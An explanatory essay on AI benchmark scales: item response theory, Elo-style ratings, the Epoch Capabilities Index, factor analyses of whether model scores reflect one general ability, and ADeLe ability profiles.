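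In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues set the scale's zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. These numbers have no meaning on their own, but readers can compare the distance between any two models with a familiar one, such as the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The model o1-mini, at 2.16, was about halfway between those two. Equal distances at different points on the scale may not amount to equal gains in competence.

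Chess ratings work on the same principle. The physicist Arpad Elo devised them to predict results between players who may never have met. On the usual scale, the probability that player i beats player j is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400)),

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are their ratings. This is the item response formula with an opponent in place of the benchmark and one slope for every match. Statisticians know it as the Bradley–Terry model. The number 400 fixes the unit, and someone still has to choose the zero point.

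The Arena leaderboard applies this to language models. People compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI reports ratings of 1,503 for Anthropic's best model in March 2026, 1,481 for OpenAI's and 1,424 for DeepSeek's. The formula predicts that Anthropic's model will win about 53% of its comparisons with OpenAI's and about 61% of those with DeepSeek's. These ratings depend on what voters like, and they place models only relative to each other. A scale fitted to benchmarks includes the tests as well as the models, so it shows which tasks a model at a given level should manage.

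The Intelligence Index contains an Elo rating as well. One of its nine tests, AA-Briefcase, sets long office projects, and other AI models judge much of the work by comparing two submissions at a time. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company fits these ratings with a variant called Crowd-BT, which allows for mistakes by the judges. If p is the probability that the first submission really is the better one, and η is the probability that the judge picks the better one, then the first submission wins with probability

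ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p).

With p = 0.80 and η = 0.90, the stronger model wins only 74% of the time. Ignoring the judge's mistakes would therefore make the two models look closer than they are.

Artificial Analysis fixes the rating of GPT-5.5 at medium effort at 1,000. To include a model's rating in its average, it subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads this test with 1,812, which becomes 66%, or just under 10 points of the index. The range of 2,000 is another convention that affects the result, since a range of 1,000 would make a lead on this test count for twice as much, as long as no rating fell outside it.

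### The data and fit of the Rosetta Stone paper

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself under consistent conditions. The other scores came from outside sources, which often used different prompts and software for different models. The team left out any model with three or fewer scores, then chose the values of C, D and α that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a mild penalty on extreme values.

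The 179 models had taken an average of 7 of the 38 benchmarks each, so about four-fifths of the table of scores was empty. The scale can be fitted despite these gaps, but comparing an early model with a recent one then relies on several intermediate comparisons, each with its own error.

The gaps are not random either, because developers may withhold unflattering results, as Epoch AI acknowledges. If they leave out a model's worst results, the fit can place the model too high, because it treats the missing tests as if nobody had run them. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish them whatever the outcome.

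The formula describes each model with one number, and it fits the scores well for something so simple. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. An R² of 0.71 means that the fit accounted for 71% of the variation between models. However, the team had already fitted the scale to these scores, and predicting the results of new tests would be harder.

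Although the fit used no release dates, the estimated capability of the leading models rose in a fairly straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The estimates also correlate with the length of task that a model can complete. These results do not prove that the scale measures competence, since newer models could be better at tests in particular, but a meaningless mixture of scores would be unlikely to produce them.

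Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. These errors leave open whether one number is enough to describe a model's competence.

A less obvious weakness is that the fit uses whole benchmarks rather than single questions. MMLU has about 16,000 questions but enters the fit as one score per model. Splitting it into halves and entering both would roughly double its weight without adding any questions. The team used averages because results for single questions are unavailable for many benchmarks, and it preferred to cover more benchmarks. This was sensible for a first attempt, but it makes a subject's weight depend partly on how benchmark makers happened to group their questions.

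The formula also assumes that scores can run from 0% to 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing alone yields 25%, and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%. One can correct for both before fitting. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* does so for a machine-learning benchmark with

corrected score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (maximum − guessing rate),

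and treats negative results as 0. If the maximum is 100%, a raw score of 40% on a test with four options becomes 20%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains a public index based on the method. The index covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses the same formula as the Rosetta Stone paper but fits it differently and uses different conventions for the scale. On the index's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a value of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

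Actual scores show roughly what those 20 points mean. In an earlier edition of Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest and GPT-5 scored 87%. On FrontierMath, they scored 1% and 25%. But an index value predicts any one score only loosely. In the same data, OpenAI's o3-mini at medium effort and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 without extended thinking both had an index value of 138.6, but one scored 64% on the mock AIME and the other 40%.

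Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, introduced the current fitting method. It produces many complete sets of plausible values for all models and benchmarks. A model's index value is its average over these sets, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The older method gave a single best value for each quantity, with error bars that showed how far the value could move before the fit became 5% worse, which was an arbitrary threshold. The Bayesian method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and lets researchers compare two models directly.

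To compare two models, one can calculate the share of sets in which the first ranks above the second. This is better than checking whether their intervals overlap, because errors in a benchmark's estimated difficulty often shift both models' estimates in the same direction.

The method starts with priors, which are assumptions about plausible values. The priors for capability and difficulty are wide and flat, so the estimates depend almost entirely on the benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* states that the fit uses only these scores and makes no assumption about how capability relates to release date, developer or compute. The index is therefore defined independently of the scale indicators, and a model's estimate is not raised in advance because the model is new, expensive or from a famous company.

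The fit also needs an assumption about noise. A score can miss its expected value by more when that value is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%. Epoch AI sets the standard deviation at

2s√(μ(1 − μ)),

where μ is the expected score and s is the noise of that benchmark at 50%. If s is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. Each benchmark has its own s, so the fit can give less weight to erratic ones.

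A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after adjustments, such as the one for guessing. All of a qualifying model's scores then count. The rule makes sense because very high and very low scores give little information about where a model belongs on the scale.

The two models that anchor the scale have no uncertainty, but only because Epoch AI fixed their values. Any other model's interval describes its position relative to those two and covers only the uncertainty that the statistical model allows for. If a developer has trained a model on leaked test questions, its value may be far too high even if its interval is narrow.

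A model's score can change even if it has no new results. Epoch AI estimates model scores and benchmark difficulties together, so adding a benchmark or another model can change the estimated difficulty of old tests and therefore the scores of old models. Globaia warns that earlier scores may move by a few points. Anyone who quotes a score from the index should therefore give the date.

### Steep and shallow benchmarks

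Two benchmarks can be equally difficult and still separate models very differently. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, which asks models to solve unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21.

For a model at 150, the expected score on WeirdML is σ(0.08 × 4.6) = σ(0.368), or 59%. On ARC-AGI it is σ(0.21 × 4.6) = σ(0.966), or 72%. Epoch AI gives these values:

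| Index value | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

(With the rounded slope, the second score in the first row comes out at 24%; the published 25% presumably comes from more exact values.)

The same gain in capability, from 140 to 150 on the index, raises the expected score by 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI but only 20 on WeirdML. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model must gain 2 ln(4)/α index points, which is about 13 for ARC-AGI and 35 for WeirdML.

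Once models score near the top of ARC-AGI, WeirdML, the shallow benchmark, becomes the more useful of the two. From 160 to 166 on the scale, the formula predicts a rise of about 3 points on ARC-AGI, from 96% to 99%, and about 8 points on WeirdML, from 76% to 84%.

The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* attributes a benchmark's steepness to how widely its questions vary in difficulty. A benchmark of 1,000 equally difficult questions is steep, which makes it very sensitive within a narrow range of ability. Spreading the 1,000 questions over many difficulties produces a shallow benchmark that works over a wide range but is noisier, because only a few questions are close to any particular model's level. Adding more questions makes either kind more precise.

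The slopes also act as weights, so nobody has to set these by hand. In a weighted average, a test with a weight of 10% keeps that weight even when it no longer separates the models. In a fitted scale, a test counts most for models near the steep part of its curve and hardly at all for models far above or below it. Someone must still choose the benchmarks, and a different list would give different values. Epoch AI points out that a highly specialised model can get a low value despite being very capable in its own field.

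### Why new benchmarks look too hard

When a benchmark is new, most models score close to 0% on it. The fit then has little to go on. Suppose the best model so far stands at 150 and scores 2%. The formula gives

D = 150 + ln(0.98/0.02) / α = 150 + 3.9/α.

With a slope of 0.21 the difficulty is about 169, and with a slope of 0.08 it is about 199. To find the slope, researchers would need to see scores rise as models improve, and so far they have not risen. Noise adds to the uncertainty, because on a test with 50 questions, a score of 2% is a single correct answer, which may have been luck.

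Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are uncertain and probably too high. A likely reason is that scores near zero rule out a low difficulty but fit a high difficulty and an extremely high one almost equally well.

When a chart places a new benchmark far above the best models, the apparent gap between AI and the benchmark may therefore reflect little more than a lack of data. The benchmark's estimated difficulty can fall quickly once a few models reach the steep part of its curve. Until then, the first model to do well on it may also be rated slightly too highly.

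### Separate values for mathematics, software and cybersecurity

Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for single fields, using a procedure explained in its *Domain-specific ECI*. These versions keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimate each model's capability from its results in that field alone. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect of a model with 160 overall, and less well on the others.

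In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* used these versions to compare each Anthropic model's software and mathematics values with its general value. Most generations were stronger in software and weaker in mathematics, though the mathematics values for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within 1 point of their general values.

The field-specific versions of the scale cannot show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in software, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every field. The gap between them would be 20 points in both fields even if AI had improved twice as much in mathematics as in software from one model to the other. The scales can still show whether one family of models has gained on the others within a field.

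The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 and fitted them together with the rest, using its older method. Some models have enough cybersecurity results to get a value for that field but not a general one. For mathematics and software, Epoch AI requires a model to have results on at least two benchmarks in the field. When a model has only two, one unusual result can change its value a lot.

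### The leading values

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on the Epoch Capabilities Index with a score of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (164) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (162). GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 (167).

A general lead of 2 points is small. Near its midpoint, a benchmark's expected score rises by α/4 for each index point. On a benchmark with a difficulty of about 165, the lead would add about 4 percentage points to the expected score if the slope were WeirdML's and about 10 if it were ARC-AGI's. By comparison, the leader is 16 points above GPT-5, which is four-fifths of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

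The Intelligence Index had a different leader in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 to GPT-6 Astra's 57 but came first on only three of the nine tests. In November the newly released Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead with 65, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The Intelligence Index and the Epoch Capabilities Index use different units, so subtracting a score on one from a score on the other is meaningless. The top scores within each index are close enough that a different choice of benchmarks could change the order.

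## Whether benchmark scores reflect one ability, several, or model size

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single value, which is reasonable only if the benchmarks behind it measure largely the same thing. Their scores are correlated, so a model that does well in mathematics usually does well in programming and general knowledge too. That could mean that models have one general ability that every test draws on, or that they have several abilities that tend to improve together. It could also mean that larger models do better at everything, in which case a fitted index would only be an indirect measure of parameter count.

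In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people. Their scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated, and he proposed that a single quantity, g, influenced all of them. Psychologists still disagree about what g is, but researchers now study AI with the statistical methods that grew out of this debate.

### Principal components and factors

Twenty benchmarks have 190 pairwise correlations, too many to interpret one by one, so researchers condense them with principal component analysis. They first rescale the scores so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. A program then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the earlier components.

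For two tests with a positive correlation r, the first component is their sum, and it accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the total variation. If r is 0.8, that is 90%. But even if r is practically zero, it is still 50%, so a high percentage means little when there are few tests. For K tests with an average correlation of r, the first component's share is at least

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K,

and exactly this much if all pairs of tests are equally correlated.

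Factor analysis starts from an assumption about how the scores arise. With a single factor, this is

score = loading × factor + remainder.

The factor is an ability that nobody observes directly. The loading is how strongly a test depends on that ability, and the remainder covers whatever is peculiar to the test, such as an awkward answer format. If two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on the only factor, their correlation should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Researchers estimate the loadings from the observed correlations. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, points out that principal component analysis has no remainder, so it treats the quirks of each test as part of the ability.

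When there are several factors, many sets of loadings fit the data equally well, just as one can describe a location by its distance north and east or by its distance north-east and north-west. Researchers usually pick a set in which each test depends mainly on one factor, because such a set is easiest to interpret. Two analysts can therefore agree about the data even if one reports a single large component and the other reports three medium-sized factors.

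### Findings since 2023

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied factor analysis to 29 models and 27 tasks from HELM. Three factors together accounted for 82% of the variation: comprehension (33%), language modelling (predicting the next piece of text, 31%) and reasoning (17%). They concluded that language model capabilities are not monolithic. But the average correlation between tasks was 0.56, so by the formula above the first principal component would have covered at least 58% of the variation, and the same data could have served as evidence for one dominant dimension.

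The three factors are also uncertain. Twenty-nine models are very few for estimating 81 loadings, and the comparative fit index, which researchers usually want to be at least 0.90, was only 0.70. A second, Bayesian analysis produced similar groups of tasks, but it used the same 29 models. Two closely related versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.6 and 3.1 on the reasoning factor, while no other model scored above 1.04. These two account for more than three-quarters of the variance in the reasoning scores, so the factor may mostly describe how they differed from the others.

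In 2024, Ilić and Gignac studied a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from research on human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. Correlations between the tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

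The four human abilities did not appear. Apart from the general factor, Ilić and Gignac found only a weaker one that combined reading with subject knowledge. They had labelled one test "reasoning" and another "knowledge", though both came from the same set of elementary mathematics questions. These two had the lowest correlation of any pair, 0.35, which is hard to reconcile with either label. Nine of the 12 tests were parts of MMLU and none tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac accept that this narrow range may have inflated the strength of the general factor. They call the factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence, because the models may be showing what they have learned and not an ability to solve new problems.

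Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, wanted to predict scores rather than explain them. They applied principal component analysis to 77 base models from 21 families, a family being a set of models that a developer has trained in the same way at different sizes. The first component, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second gave more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. Together the three reached about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9):

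component = θ × log(compute) + ν.

The constants θ and ν differ between model families because some developers get more capability from the same compute. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, researchers accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, in which a model acts over many steps. A few components can therefore help predict results on tests that were not used to calculate them.

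Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even larger first component, at 90%, but only 19 of his 39 models had scores on all five of the benchmarks he used for it. The following table puts the four samples on a common footing:

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | at least 58% (calculated from the average) |
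| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | at least 75% (calculated from the average) |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | not reported | nearly 80% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | about 0.87 (calculated from the share) | 90% |

### From correlated scores to a general ability

The argument for a general ability is that scores on different tests correlate, one component accounts for most of the variation, and the simplest explanation is a single cause that affects every test. Because this cause would improve performance on every kind of task, it would deserve to be called a general ability.

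The correlations and the large component are well established, but they may not have a single cause. Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric g", a statistical summary of test scores, from "psychological g", a real capacity that makes the scores correlate. One can accept the statistical summary without believing that the capacity exists. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that correlations arise easily, even if no single process is general, when each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, because any two tests will then have some processes in common.

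Among language models, differences in size alone can make unrelated skills look like one ability. Suppose that arithmetic and history are unrelated skills, but large models are better at both. Four small models have these scores, with arithmetic first: (25, 25), (25, 35), (35, 25) and (35, 35). Four large models score (65, 65), (65, 75), (75, 65) and (75, 75). Among the small models, the correlation between arithmetic and history is zero, because a model good at arithmetic is no more likely than the others to be good at history. The same is true among the large models. But when all eight are pooled, the correlation is 0.94, and the first principal component accounts for 97% of the variation.

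The size of the correlation depends on which models are in the sample. If the large models scored only 10 points more than the small ones instead of 40, the pooled correlation would be 0.50. In general it is

r = V / (V + U),

where V is the variance that comes from size and U is the variance within each size group, provided that both are the same for the two tests. A researcher can raise r simply by adding very small and very large models.

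Real samples include models of very different sizes. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, the largest model had about 1,300 times as many parameters as the smallest. So the fact that test scores correlate more strongly among models than among people does not show that models are more general. Ilić and Gignac attribute part of the difference to the reliability of their tests, many of which had hundreds of questions. On the six shortest tests alone, the average correlation dropped from 0.73 to 0.63, still well above the human figure. The wide range of model sizes may well explain much of the remaining difference.

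Release date can have the same effect, since newer models tend to do better at everything. Krakauer tested this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing only the deviations from that line. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation among the deviations was 0.71. General improvement over time therefore explains some of the pattern, but most of it remains, at least in these 19 models.

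Krakauer's other findings are weaker. He reports that the general factor's share of the variance fell from a peak of 92% to 64% once reasoning models arrived in September 2024, but the later group had only four models and the earlier one eight. After removing the first component, he also found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialised abilities that the general factor had hidden, but arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same average. When the first component weights five tests almost equally, as it did here, each model's five remaining deviations sum to about zero. Positive deviations must then be offset by negative ones, and the expected average correlation is about −1/4. The two correlations that stayed clearly positive are more interesting, between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59)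 and between school arithmetic and programming (0.53).

### Controlling for parameter count

Kearns tested the role of size on a far larger sample of 4,395 open models, with less than 1 billion to more than 140 billion parameters, using 19 subtasks of the reasoning benchmark BBH. For each subtask, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count, with a lower limit to allow for guessing. The fit was best for Ruin Names (R² = 0.52), which asks for the funniest misspelling of a famous name, and worst for Web of Lies (R² = 0.12), a puzzle about who is telling the truth. Parameter count therefore left between 48% and 88% of the variation in scores unexplained, depending on the subtask.

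He then correlated what remained after subtracting these predictions. The average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so differences in parameter count account for roughly a quarter of it. The first component's share fell from about 62% to 49%. In the example with arithmetic and history, the same step would have reduced the correlation to zero.

The remaining 0.48 need not come from a general ability. Two models with the same number of parameters may have been trained on very different amounts of text, and the one trained on more would probably do better on most subtasks. Models also differ in their post-training. Parameter count is only one part of scale, and Kearns did not control for training compute.

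His main proposal is a *structured capabilities model*, which combines factor analysis with the scaling laws that link performance to size. It first corrects each score for guessing and converts it so that an S-shaped relation becomes a straight line. It then assumes that each latent ability depends partly on size,

ability = w × log(parameter count) + the model's own deviation,

and that each converted score is a weighted sum of such abilities plus an error for that subtask. Size can therefore affect scores only through the abilities, and two models of the same size can still differ in ability.

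An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the subtasks shared. The structured model produced three substantial factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The largest loaded most heavily on simple tasks such as counting objects and looking things up in a table. The second covered sarcasm, humour and judgements about causes. The third, which only the largest models had to any great degree, covered puzzles that require keeping track of many steps. Kearns concludes that the single general factor was an illusion and a proxy for model size.

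His own results don't support that conclusion very well. He also fitted a version that converted the scores in the same way but contained no information about size, and its three main factors had almost exactly the same shares, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the conversion alone removed the dominant factor. The new factors were also still related to size. Parameter count explained between 38% and 55% of the variation in the three new factors, compared with 47% in the old dominant one. The thesis does show that the number of abilities an analyst finds can depend on whether they assume that scores rise with ability in a straight line or an S-shaped curve.

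A test on unseen tasks is more informative than the shape of the factors. Kearns left out one subtask at a time and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. He used the lower-scoring 80% of models to learn how the missing subtask depended on those abilities, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. He compared this with the principal components that Ruan and colleagues use and with parameter count alone:

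| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Abilities from the structured model | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.561 |

The structured model's lead over principal components is not statistically significant (p = 0.637). It did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, and a fair coin tossed 19 times would land heads at least 12 times in about 18% of trials. One subtask, about the order of events, produced about 70% of the difference between the two averages. But both methods predicted performance better than parameter count did on all 19 subtasks, usually by a wide margin. A model's results on other reasoning tasks are therefore a much better guide than its size to how well it will do on a new one. An index that was only a proxy for parameter count could not predict better than parameter count itself.

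### Size as a cause of competence

Controlling for model size is a sensible way to check whether a general factor reflects anything besides size, but a poor way to measure competence. If larger models can do more because they are larger, controlling for size removes part of the competence being measured.

The fall in correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 is also ambiguous. It does not refute a single general ability, because it could occur with or without one. If larger models have more of a general ability that improves both arithmetic and history, comparing only models of the same size would hold much of that ability constant, and the correlation would fall. The correlation would also fall if there were no general ability and size improved arithmetic and history separately.

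The structured model treats size as a contributor to each ability instead of subtracting it out. It still can't show what causes what, because the data, as Kearns says, are observational. An experiment that trained a model further on one skill and tested whether its other skills improved would be more revealing.

Older evidence on instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions, suggests that models have more than one ability. Burnell and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models tended to do better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting text (−0.50). If models had only one ability, a change in it could not improve one and worsen the other. The study compared different models rather than testing the same model before and after tuning, but the result is plausible because instruction tuning trains a model to give useful answers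 instead of likely continuations.

### Differences between developers

If one number described a model completely, the errors in its predicted scores would be random. In the Rosetta Stone fit, the errors depended partly on the developer. Ho and colleagues call this "weak evidence" that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks that involve images.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such patterns with a principal component analysis of nearly the same data. The first component gave every benchmark a positive weight and accounted for about half of the variation. The second gave high positive weights to agent tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weights to understanding video, judging physical scenes and solving very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored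 highest on it were all Claude models. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 at the bottom.

This second component was only borderline distinguishable from what random data would produce. Epoch AI also filled in many missing scores from the five most similar models, and an error in that step could create or blur a pattern. Epoch AI's later values for software and mathematics show the same tilt in most generations of Claude models, which makes the pattern more credible.

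The general component accounts for about half of the variation, much less than the 80 or 90% in some earlier studies. This may be partly because the analysis used only benchmarks from 2023 onwards and included agent tasks and images. Leaving out older benchmarks also tends to leave out older and weaker models, and a narrower range of models lowers the correlations even if the skills are the same, as in the arithmetic and history example.

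The essay offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, improving one underlying ability makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on industry-specific training data also suggests a contingent world, although training on one industry's tasks might still help with others.

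One could test this with a benchmark for an unusual skill that developers have not trained for. If scores on it still rose with the general component, that would support the deep explanation. But outsiders cannot see the training data, so it is hard for them to know which skills count as unusual. The choice of benchmark could also be biased, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract the most attention.

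A general factor can reflect only the abilities that the chosen benchmarks test, so it can miss some weaknesses. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. They then gave several leading models tests from clinical psychology. In one, the model searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that it has already ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only pictures of the boxes and 0.99 when it also got a text description, although the text added no new information. Eleven people averaged 0.98 when they, too, could see their earlier moves, and people's scores did not differ significantly between text and pictures.

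### Four abilities and a comparison with people

A single ability scale fails most clearly when researchers include people on it. Most people solve nearly all of ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles but score close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. On a single scale, a person who is more likely than a model to solve a puzzle must have a higher ability value, and should therefore beat the model on every benchmark, including the science questions, so no choice of values can reproduce both results.

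In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, therefore published a version of the Epoch index with four abilities. Its formula is a multidimensional form of item response theory:

expected score = c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d).

Here θ₁ to θ₄ are the abilities of a model or person, a₁ to a₄ are their weights for a benchmark, d is the benchmark's difficulty and c is the score from guessing. Because the formula adds the abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The Lab also tried a formula in which a task requires all the relevant abilities at once, but the fit never converged.

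The human test-takers form nine tiers, from the average human to committees of domain experts. The Lab named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract or visual puzzles | Probably above the average human, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, FrontierMath | Probably above all nine tiers |
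| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated tests | Unknown, because nobody ran these tests on the newest models |

The data don't fully support the names given to these abilities. On a test of hazardous knowledge in chemistry, the best model scored 81%, while human experts in the field scored 43%. As the Lab says, this shows a wide memory for facts rather than skill at doing science. The fourth ability may just reflect the age of its benchmarks, because those that define it most purely were last used on models from mid-2024 or earlier.

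The greatest problem is a lack of scores. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, which is about six scores per test-taker. When the Lab fitted the formula without further assumptions, repeated runs on the same data produced two different sets of abilities. The results still differed after the Lab required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and committees to be at least as good as their members. The runs produced the same set of abilities only after the Lab added a mild expectation that each new release in a model family improves on the last, by more if more time has passed.

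Because of that expectation, the estimated abilities of a new model with few scores depend partly on its release date, whereas the values of the original Epoch index are independent of date by definition. This matters little for models with many results but a great deal for the newest models, which often have few.

The four-ability version predicted left-out scores far better than a single scale did. Some of that advantage probably comes from the human test-takers, whom a single scale was bound to misplace, so the result is weaker evidence that four dimensions are needed to describe the scores of models alone.

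Even with all the assumptions in place, 4 of the 10 runs reached a second solution. It has the same four abilities and fits the scores equally well, but it places the human tiers differently. The majority solution puts the best models above the average human in fluid intelligence, while the second puts them still below, but close to passing every human tier on agentic tasks. The Lab proposes collecting more data to address this, especially better human results on agentic tasks and results for new models on the old benchmarks.

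## Profiles of several abilities

An ability profile gives a system a separate rating for each of several abilities. Suppose System M gets 5.5 for medical knowledge and 3.5 for logical reasoning, and System L gets the reverse. Both average 4.5, so a hospital that looked only at the average would have no reason to prefer either. A hospital that looked at the profiles would choose System M for hard medical questions.

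The four abilities in the Policy Lab's index came from a statistical fit, and repeated runs on the same scores gave different results. Choosing the abilities first and then rating how much of each a task requires avoids this problem. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which Nature published in 2026. They named their collection of rated tasks ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". A system's ADeLe profile depends only on its own answers, whereas new results from other systems can shift its score in an index such as Epoch AI's.

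### Rating what a task demands

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge of the natural, social, applied and formal sciences and of everyday life. The other two describe things that make a task harder without requiring more of any ability. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to finish the task. Ten easy sums, marked correct only if all ten are right, are harder than one but take no more skill at arithmetic. Atypicality is how unlikely the task is to have appeared in books or online, where a model could have memorised it. A separate number gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

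Each scale has a rubric for levels 0 to 5, with three sample tasks per level. On the scale for learning and abstraction, naming Abraham Lincoln's father is level 0 and continuing the sequence a, c, e, g is level 1. Working out the meaning and grammar of an invented word from several sentences is level 3. On most of the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate study and graduate study.

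Zhou and colleagues wanted a given level to be equally demanding on every scale. Their rule of thumb is that about one person in 10^(l − 1) can solve an item of level l, which means 1 in 100 at level 3 and 1 in 10,000 at level 5. They also state the rule as a requirement that 95% of random groups of 10^l people should contain at least one person who succeeds. That implies a success rate of roughly 3 in 10^l, or 1 in 330 at level 3, so the two versions differ by a factor of about three. They based the rule on education statistics and did not give the items to a sample of people.

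They took the items from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read each item with each rubric, reasoned step by step and rated it with a whole number from 0 to 5. After they removed faulty items, 16,108 remained, with 289,944 ratings.

### From answers to an ability level

To profile a system, researchers run it on the items and mark each answer right or wrong. For each scale, they plot the success rate against the demand level. An item counts towards a scale only if none of its demands on other scales is higher. Without this rule, failing a very hard physics question that involves a little logic would count as failing an easy logic question.

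The plot usually slopes downwards, and the team fits an S-shaped curve to it:

success = σ(k(θ − d)).

Here d is the demand level, k is the steepness of the curve and θ is the system's ability. As in item response theory, the ability is the demand level at which the success rate is 50%, so a system with an ability of 4 should fail half of the level-4 items. In practice the team uses the area under the curve, which nearly equals θ for any system that almost always succeeds at level 0.

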